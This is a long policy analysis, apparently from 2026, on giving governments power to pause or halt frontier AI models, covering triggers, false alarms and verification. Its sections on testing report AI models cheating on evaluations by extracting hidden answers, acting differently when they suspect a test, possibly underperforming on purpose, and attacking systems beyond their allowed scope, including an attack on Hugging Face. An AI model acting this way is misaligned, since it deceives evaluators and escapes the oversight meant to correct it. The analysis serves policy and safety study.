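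The wait would also give people more time to inspect a model before it could sabotage safety research or shape its successor to share its aims. The wait is much longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested. To enforce it, auditors would have to tell whether a company was using a model to improve AI or for ordinary programming.

The risk limit comes closest to reversing the burden of proof, because a company would need outside assessors to find its plans safe enough. Lifland and colleagues mention a limit of 1 percent per month on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. MIRI would consider this far too high. A company at the limit for a year would create a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The assessors would also need to estimate these risks accurately, and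 Lifland and colleagues admit that the estimates are subjective enough for incompetent or malicious officials to misuse them.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a version of pacing that sets danger thresholds for automated AI research. A company would have to shift computing power and staff to safety work or new applications only if it crossed one. As with an emergency power, the burden of proof falls on those who want to intervene, but the intervention redirects the company's work instead of stopping it.

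### What the public wants

Half of US adults said in a September 2026 Politico poll that AI development should be paused. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) reports that six in ten also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". The poll came after a summer of news about AI agents escaping their developers' control, so support may fall if there are no more incidents.

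In early October, 64 percent of US adults surveyed by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27 percent thought the pace was "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

The second poll supports pacing at least as well as a halt, since people who think AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down. The Politico result is more direct, but half is not a clear majority, and agreeing to a pause is easier than accepting one that lasts decades or delays a medical treatment. Support for the specific bills may also be lower. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

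## The case against giving officials a power to halt

An official who can halt a dangerous AI system can also halt a safe one, by mistake or on purpose. Some critics expect the leading companies to shape the proposed powers for their own benefit. Others expect politicians to misuse the powers, or think the effort would be better spent elsewhere. Only a few critics reject every version of such a power.

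### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses regulation to its own advantage, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of attempting this with his November plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. Sacks thinks the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

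Suppose outside tests and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 percent for a startup that earns $100 million. The startup might have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

Sacks also questions the companies' motives. When they called for a slowdown in September, he replied that they didn't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had renewed interest in AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

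The companies did pause some training without permission that summer, but a company that pauses alone for long loses ground to its rivals. The companies' motives also don't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is as suspicious of Anthropic as Sacks is, and points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and wants regulation, because he expects the worst results from an unrestrained race. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a similar position.

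Congress could avoid much of the problem by requiring audits only from the largest developers, while letting an emergency halt order reach any company whose model meets the trigger. Audits cost money every year, but a power to issue halt orders costs a small company almost nothing unless it receives one. The revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act protects startups, but safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customize.

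Companies could also influence who gets halted once a law is in force. The evidence behind the June export order against Anthropic reportedly came from Amazon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate, but a rival might have more. Officials would need testers who gain nothing from the result. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns against copying credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, these agencies gave top grades to many shaky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks behind them. Lorica prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail and uses independent standards.

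### A switch in political hands

A government that can switch off a widely used service can use that power to punish the company behind it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the June order had a plausible legal framework but called it "standardless". Commerce had not published its legal basis, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards was. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. His department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over blacklisting the company.

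None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Sacks defended it as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But an official could have sent the same letter out of spite or caution, and without a public standard, outsiders had no good way to tell which.

A government could also use the power against a service's users. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off some users without cutting off everyone. That would help stop a criminal, but an official could demand that a company cut off a newspaper or an opponent's election campaign.

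Refusing to create a new power would not remove the danger of abuse, because officials already have looser powers. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Such a law might leave officials less room for abuse than they have now, provided it also stops them from using the older powers for the same purpose.

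Several safeguards would make political misuse harder. The law could require officials to publish their findings, leaving out details that would help attackers, and to explain why they had not restricted comparable models. A judge could then check whether they had singled out one company. If restrictions expired quickly, officials would have to produce current evidence to renew them. The law could also forbid officials to decide who may use a model based on people's opinions.

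A threat that never becomes an order would escape most of these checks. An official can ask a company to delay a release and hint at the consequences of refusing, and the company may agree without telling anyone. Congress could require officials to report such requests to it within a few days. That would not stop every private threat, but it would make hiding one illegal.

### Who decides, what stops and when

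Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

The proposals name different decision-makers. If Congress and California each created a power to halt, federal officials might want a model to keep running while the state ordered it to stop. The company would need to know which decision prevailed.

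It is also unclear what a company must stop when ordered to "shut down a model". The order might cover one version or every later version, and it might or might not include products that other companies have built on the model. Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that the switch metaphor hides how AI models work. A popular model runs on thousands of machines and inside products whose users may not know they depend on it.

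Deciding when to act is even harder if officials cannot easily observe the trigger. One trigger in the Kill Switch Act is an AI system hiding its abilities, and FindLaw asks how anyone would know if systems became very good at this. Lorica sees a similar problem with proposals to pause AI that improves itself, and isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. For example, an engineer might use a coding agent to improve the software that trains the next model, or let the agent run experiments and choose the best results.

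Vagueness gives a hostile official more excuses to act. It may also make a cautious official wait too long, for fear of losing in court.

Vague wording is a reason to write a better law, though, and other safety laws work despite fairly general terms. US mine inspectors, for example, can order miners out of an area if they find an "imminent danger". They know from many past accidents what such a danger looks like, whereas AI officials would have much less experience. Congress could make up for some of that inexperience by naming the harms in the law and requiring an agency to publish and regularly update the tests that count as evidence of them. It could also name one federal decision-maker, say whether state orders remain valid, and require each halt order to list the versions and uses it covers.

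Some vagueness would remain, because nobody can list every danger in advance. The law could allow officials to act on an unlisted danger but limit them to mild, brief measures until a judge or Congress approved stronger or longer ones.

### When the shutdown does the damage

A halt order can hurt people even when officials are honest and the law is clear. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They write that a model failure at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in.

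A shutdown can be worse than an ordinary breakdown because it affects every customer at once. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to its neighbors. But if ten hospitals in a city depend on the same model, a halt order affects all ten, and none can easily help the others. An order can also affect customers in other countries. An article from NEPIC, a British industry group, points out that the June order cut off the UK without warning.

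Two opinion articles reject mandatory kill switches altogether. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the scenarios behind the Kill Switch Act as science fiction. A CyberScoop article argues that a kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit and defenders will often fail to protect. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that would have let the US government read private communications. An attacker who gained control of a model's kill switch could cut off every hospital and utility that relied on the model.

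The comparison fits a switch built into a product that customers run themselves, but it fits less well when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can already stop it. The Kill Switch Act would not let the government shut models down remotely. But a fast, well-rehearsed shutdown procedure would still tempt attackers, so developers should protect it at least as carefully as the model's weights, for example by requiring two people to approve its use.

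Essential services need backups whether or not officials can order a shutdown, since a cyberattack or a developer's decision could also make a model unavailable. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place now, before changing course becomes too expensive. TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider the possibility of a shutdown in their contracts with AI suppliers, but the notice or compensation a contract can promise would not keep a water plant running.

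The most useful provision would require essential services to keep a substitute ready, such as a model from another supplier or staff who can do the work by hand, and to practice switching to it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on a model and each has a 5 percent chance that its substitute will fail when needed. A halt order would leave about 50 hospitals with neither the model nor a working substitute. If regular practice cut the chance of failure to half a percent, that number would fall to about five. Moving a service to an earlier version of the model, one of the milder measures in the Kill Switch Act, may not help if that version shares the flaw that prompted the order.

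Officials could also give hospitals and utilities a few extra days to switch. That would be reasonable if the danger came from criminals misusing the model elsewhere, but not if the model itself were attacking the systems it ran on. The substitute therefore has to be ready before the emergency.

### Resilience and lost benefits

Even a well-designed halt power might be the wrong priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a broad set of defenses against AI risks. They consider the most neglected of these to be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what controlling a few developers can achieve. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than AI, so a new model's effects depend heavily on how well institutions adapt.

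The case against a power to halt is strongest for dangers that many models could cause. If officials halt one company's model and another company releases an equally dangerous one six months later, the halt gives at most six months of protection. A repaired flaw in a hospital's software, by contrast, stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar objection from the UK government, which in September rejected calls for a kill switch because systems built in the United States would continue. That objection has less force in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

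The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, applies this reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. It takes loss of control seriously but favors improving test environments over pausing development. It argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more human labor, so defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead. A halt order that withdrew a model from everyone would also take it from defenders.

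Other critics emphasize the benefits people would lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families, and that many of the direst risks remain speculative. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a much weaker one to an order that stops one model for a few weeks, because most customers could use another model in the meantime.

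Supporters of a halt power can answer that building resilience takes time, which a halt can provide. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time. They object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They might approve of the delay in Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, since it gave defenders time to find and repair flaws. Resilience also has limits, because measures such as hospital backups would not help much against a superintelligence that people could not stop.

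Resilience may also be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, though a commitment does not by itself repair software or train hospital staff. To make sure a halt is more than a delay, Congress could require officials who extend an order to report what people have repaired since the order began and what work remains.

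### What a narrower power might look like

Several of these critics could consistently support a limited halt power. Rozenshtein asks for standards and a process, and Castro's statement is about a permanent ban. Lorica thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low and prefers to rely on existing laws, but he considers short delays to finish safety testing a reasonable compromise. He also supports security requirements for training and sees merit in making companies evaluate a model before using it to build the next. He is less convinced that they should have to wait until the public has used the model for three to nine months, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools.

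The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act have already accepted that a response can be gradual. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish suspending a system, with its weights and current state saved, from deleting it permanently. They ask whether an off-switch would be lawful if some future AI had legal rights, and conclude that suspension would be lawful in almost every case. The distinction is useful even if AI never has rights, because a company can recover from a mistaken suspension much more easily than from a mistaken deletion.

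The table shows how a law might match stronger measures to stronger evidence. The time limits are only illustrations, and a judge would have to approve any order that lasted more than three days.

| Measure | What officials would have to show | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one test or internal project | An agent has reached systems outside its test environment | 7 days |
| Slow a model or disable one of its abilities | The model is contributing to serious harm | 30 days |
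| Withdraw a model from everyone except vetted defenders and services still switching to a substitute | Milder measures have failed or clearly would fail | 30 days |
| Suspend a model everywhere and keep its weights | Continued use in any setting threatens many lives | 30 days, renewable on new evidence |

Giving officials a range of measures, from slowing a model to stopping it, would meet many of the narrower objections, but it would make the law more complicated. It also would not satisfy someone who thinks officials should never be able to stop a model. Officials might feel obliged to try the mildest measure first while the harm spread. The law should let them start with whichever measure the evidence supports, because slowing a model would achieve little if it were already copying its weights to other computers.

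## Whether danger can be recognized in time to stop

A law that matches each halt to the evidence works only if someone finds that evidence in time. The trigger for a halt could be the computing power used in training, a test score, an incident, or expert judgment.

| Trigger | Earliest warning | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training starts | Flags safe and dangerous models alike, and misses efficient ones |
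| Test score | During training | Misses abilities that testers fail to draw out or a model hides |
| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Rarely a false alarm, but easy to misread |
| Expert judgment | Any time | Experts disagree about the same evidence |

The computing power used in training gives the earliest warning of danger but is a poor guide to what a model will do. If one large model in 50 is dangerous, a rule that halts every large training run stops 49 harmless models for each dangerous one. The rule also misses more dangerous models as training methods improve, because later models reach the same ability with less computing power. A computing threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to test than for choosing which to stop, unless no test can be trusted to identify the dangerous ones, as supporters of a long halt believe.

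Incidents reveal danger late, but a small one can warn of a larger one, as the alert of June 27 could have done. An incident can also correct an earlier judgment. In its September system card for its version 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because its agents' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

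People can still disagree about what an incident means. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, in a way the company had not expected. Many researchers worry more about a model that only pretends to pursue its assigned goal. An official could reasonably treat the attack as a failure of one test environment or as a sign of worse to come, and the two readings would justify very different orders.

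Experts who weigh all of this together don't always agree. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. METR estimated this fall that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He calls such judgments "a function of vibes", though he adds that most of them turn out well.

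### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. In the following example, all the numbers are illustrative. One model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The share of halts that are justified is then

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14 percent,

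or about one in seven. A fifth of the dangerous models pass.

Adding a second test with the same accuracy can reduce either kind of error, but it increases the other. The table shows the results of each rule for 5,000 imaginary models, 100 of them dangerous, if the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Halts that are justified | Dangerous models that pass |
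|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 490 | 14% | 20 |
| Halt if either of two tests flags the model | 96 | 931 | 9% | 4 |
| Halt only if both tests flag it | 64 | 49 | 57% | 36 |

A law could use both rules. One flag would trigger a pause of a few days for closer testing, and two would justify a longer halt. Many companies would then face a needless short pause, but few would face a needless long halt.

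Ordering halts may still be worthwhile even if six in seven are mistaken. With the single test, officials order 570 halts to stop 80 dangerous models, or about seven halts per dangerous model. The policy makes sense if stopping one dangerous model does more good than seven halts do harm. That is easy to believe if each halt lasts a week, but much less so if it lasts a year. The test's alarms would also be right more often if dangerous models were more common. If one model in five were dangerous, about two in three alarms would be right.

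Independence is the weakest assumption here. Suppose 15 of the 20 dangerous models that pass the first test do so because they recognize tests and behave well in them. Those 15 would also pass the second test. Halting on either flag would then miss about 15 dangerous models instead of 4, so the second test would add little.

### A model that cheated on its test

METR had trouble estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the coding tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

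METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

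If a law had set its threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it under two of these three methods. None of the methods is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting every one as a success probably overstates it. A law that relies on a score has to specify the scoring method before the test, or a company and a regulator will each choose the method that suits them.

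METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. That was a sensible judgment, but a trend is least useful for assessing a model that departs from it, which is the case that worries people most. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

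METR found the cheating partly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had detected undesirable behavior and the company had told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A trigger for halting development that relies only on the rate of misbehavior therefore cannot distinguish a safer model from one that hides its misbehavior better.

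### Models that recognize a test

Later models gave testers more reason to worry about this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. In 51 percent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo, which had three days for its tests, did not consider this substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

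OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that future versions will always know when they are being evaluated unless OpenAI changes its approach. The finding clearly points toward greater awareness, but it doesn't establish that future versions will always have it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for a trigger only if it changes what the model does. A small experiment suggests that it sometimes does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then repeated the test with an added sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only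 from 57 percent to 53 percent. If the 7 percent figure were Fable 5.2's official score, it would understate the model's cheating by a factor of about five. But the comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also cause false alarms. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, all of them simulated. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out such access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI does not yet know whether that is why it attacked. The test would overstate the danger of a model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as fake. However,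 models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that those systems were simulated.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by basing the test on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Another model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose Astra's simulated run 43 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

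This is better evidence than an artificial puzzle provides, but a model can still suspect that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, against 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, but OpenAI could not exclude cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

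### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Anthropic's higher biology threshold applies to a model that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. To check Mythos 5.2 against it, Anthropic had expert teams use the model on difficult research problems and had graders assess their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

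Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold. But he wants the company to say which result would have put it above it, and he is "not convinced" that the method would catch a step change in advance. He also worries that GPT-6.2 Astra might deliberately underperform on biology tests, where some of its scores fell slightly. SecureBio's outside assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes in that model's biological abilities and no distinct jump. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a large jump, although a model that underperformed for one tester might do the same for another.

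A model's ability to complete a dangerous project can jump from one version to the next because gains on each step compound. Suppose a project has five steps and the model must succeed at all of them. A version that succeeds at each step half the time completes the project about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), while a new version that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A test of the whole project would give little warning of this jump. Testers who scored each step separately would see it coming, provided they had identified the right steps.

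### When tests led to restrictions

Despite these weaknesses, developers have held models back because of test results. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public after testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic says its formal policy did not require this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company showed the US government what those models could do, then limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

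OpenAI's slowdown of Astra also began with evidence about the model's abilities. Models based on Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them widely as coding agents, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet its new safeguards.

Outside testers have found problems quickly enough for a company to fix them. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and reported four days later that an early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters might have protected the public even without the correction.

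With Mythos Preview and Astra, testers found an ability or early evidence of one. A model that breaks into a browser in a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the skill, the right tools or the inclination to show it. A high score is therefore a much stronger reason to restrict a model than a low score is to release one. On July 9, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the top. Two days later, Sol and the unreleased prototype were attacking Hugging Face. The rating may still have been correct, because the prototype did most of the damage and OpenAI had switched off the usual filters, but it gave no warning of the attack.

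### Checking predictions afterward

Nobody knows how close the real figures are to the 80 percent and 10 percent in the example. Companies could start to find out by recording predictions before each release and publishing what happened afterward. OpenAI's simulation already offers a partial prediction, with a serious-flag rate of about 0.06 percent for Astra on internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitors now cover all of Astra's work with tools, so the company could publish the rate for comparable real tasks. In a related check, OpenAI found that Astra reasons about how people will grade or monitor it almost equally often in simulated and real work.

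Outsiders could then score the forecasts. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A tester who gave a 10 percent chance to an event that then happened would score 0.81, and one who gave it 60 percent would score 0.16. Catastrophes are too rare to score, so the forecasts would have to concern smaller events, such as unauthorized access or deleted data. Poor forecasts of these small failures would be a strong reason to doubt that testers could foresee a large one, though good forecasts would not prove that they could.

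Measuring how many dangerous models a test misses requires models whose dangers are already known. Researchers could train harmless stand-ins, each with a hidden ability or habit, and ask testers to find it without telling them what it is. With about 60 stand-ins, they could estimate a catch rate near 80 percent to within about 10 percentage points. Some stand-ins would need to actively conceal the ability or habit, since those are the ones two tests are most likely to both miss.

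False alarms are harder to count, because no one sees how a halted model would have behaved if it had been released. When a filter on a public product is too strict, users complain and the company can adjust it. After a halt, officials would have to find out for themselves whether the model was safe, by having testers keep studying it in containment or by watching what happens when another company releases a similar one.

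Besides test scores, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for examining a developer's internal incidents and assessing whether training might suppress signs of worse problems and whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. Outsiders cannot do this with access only to a public product. Lorica, who doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough, reports that Anthropic has started giving METR researchers access like that of its employees.

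If forecasts made with such access proved accurate across several generations of models and several companies, the case for stopping only on evidence of danger would be much stronger. If models kept doing things their testers had rated very unlikely, lawmakers would have good reason to require proof of safety first.

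## Whether a halt order would reach what it must stop

Even if testers recognize a dangerous model in time, an order to stop it binds only the people who receive it. Other copies may be running in another country or on machines nobody knows about. The table lists the places a model might be, from easiest to hardest to reach.

| Where the model is | Who would have to act | What a US order can do |
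|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Stop every copy there |
| A cloud partner's servers | The partner, and perhaps a foreign government | Stop the copies the order covers |
| A thief's computers | Police, intelligence agencies and cloud companies | Stop the copies that investigators find |
| Anywhere, as an open-weight model | Download sites, cloud companies and every user | Slow new downloads |
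| A foreign developer's servers | That country's government | Nothing directly |

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers without anyone's help, as Anthropic did in June. The developer still has to find every version, and OpenAI overlooked one in July.

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run copies in their own data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude this way. A developer can ask these companies to stop, but officials would be safer naming them in the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cloud company might count as a covered company if its revenue from the model passed the bill's threshold, but one below the threshold would not. A cloud company with servers abroad might also get conflicting instructions from another government. Lawmakers could require each developer to keep a current list of everyone who runs its models, so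 that officials are less likely to miss a copy.

No such list would cover stolen weights. A thief doesn't need a large data center, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and 16 would leave some memory for the model's computations. With so few chips, though, the thief could not run many copies at once. If the thief rented the chips, the cloud company could cut them off once investigators had identified the account. If the thief owned them, officials would have to find the building, and a foreign government might have to agree to a search.

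Download sites could stop offering an open-weight model and cloud companies could refuse to run it, but existing copies would keep working on private machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one such model, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and it never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, GLM-5.3, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test for about $1,000 each.

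The best closed models are still well ahead of open-weight models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated company had nobody defending it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the overall gap. If that estimate is right and an order withdrew a US model because of its hacking ability, anyone could download a similar one about half a year later.

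A US order has no direct force over a developer in Beijing. The United States can make chips harder to get, but only the Chinese government could order the developer to stop. It would have little reason to do so unless it could check that American companies had stopped too.

### How to check that training has stopped

A halt to training would be harder to confirm than the withdrawal of a model, which customers would notice. A training run has no customers, and from the outside, a data center that is training a model looks much like one that is running a model to answer users' questions.

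Compliance is easiest to check within one country. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors with access to the companies' systems could look for chips doing anything else. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require some form of pacing today with almost no preparation. A US rule would cover most of the world's capacity, since Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

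MIRI's proposed agreement has to work between the United States and China, which don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues base its checks on the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialized. The checks have four parts:

1. Governments find the chips that already exist. They combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections on demand.
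2. They follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them.
3. Inspectors with continuing physical access to data centers check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this work and reduce the number of visits.
4. Inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments also interview researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

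Scher and colleagues reject two easier ways to track chips. Countries could register their chips voluntarily, but each would suspect the others of hiding some. Inspectors could track only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones, but a hidden cluster of old chips would be just as dangerous however many chips others own.

### What the checks could miss

Detection alone cannot stop a government that breaks the agreement openly. The other members would have to respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt the project. They might have little time, because the agreement lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if everyone dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose the more permissive version so people could keep using today's AI.

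Scher and colleagues also say the agreement could fail because of secret state projects or countries outside it, and admit that they cannot predict how well the checks would work. They think that large secret facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build some as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power.

Better algorithms would make the inspectors' job harder every year by shrinking the clusters they must watch for. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would be too many. The agreement restricts research to prevent this, but a breakthrough could come with little warning. A method unlike deep learning, the approach behind today's models, might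 need very few chips from the start.

Smuggling shows how hard it would be even to find the chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That would buy about 96,000 H100s at 2025 prices. A tenth of those in one building could reach the agreement's upper training limit in about two and a half days. Inspectors would have an advantage over US customs officers, because China would have promised to help find the chips. But that promise would help least if the Chinese government itself was hiding them, which is the case that matters most.

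### What a wait costs the leader

One objection to a US halt without an agreement is that China would use the time to catch up. How much it could catch up during a short halt depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models.

Suppose a US company is six months ahead and has to wait 90 days. If its rivals keep their pace, the lead shrinks from six months to three. If half of their progress depends on new American models, they advance by only a month and a half, which leaves a lead of four and a half months. If all of it does, the lead stays at six. In general, the remaining lead is

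L − w(1 − c),

where L is the original lead, w is the length of the wait, and c is the share of the rivals' progress that depends on the leader's new work.

The longest wait in Amodei's November plan is ninety days. It should delay the leading company by less than three months, since some of the company's work would continue. But the company would have to wait again with each much stronger model. If every wait did set it back three months, two of them would use up its lead.

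### How far behind Chinese models are

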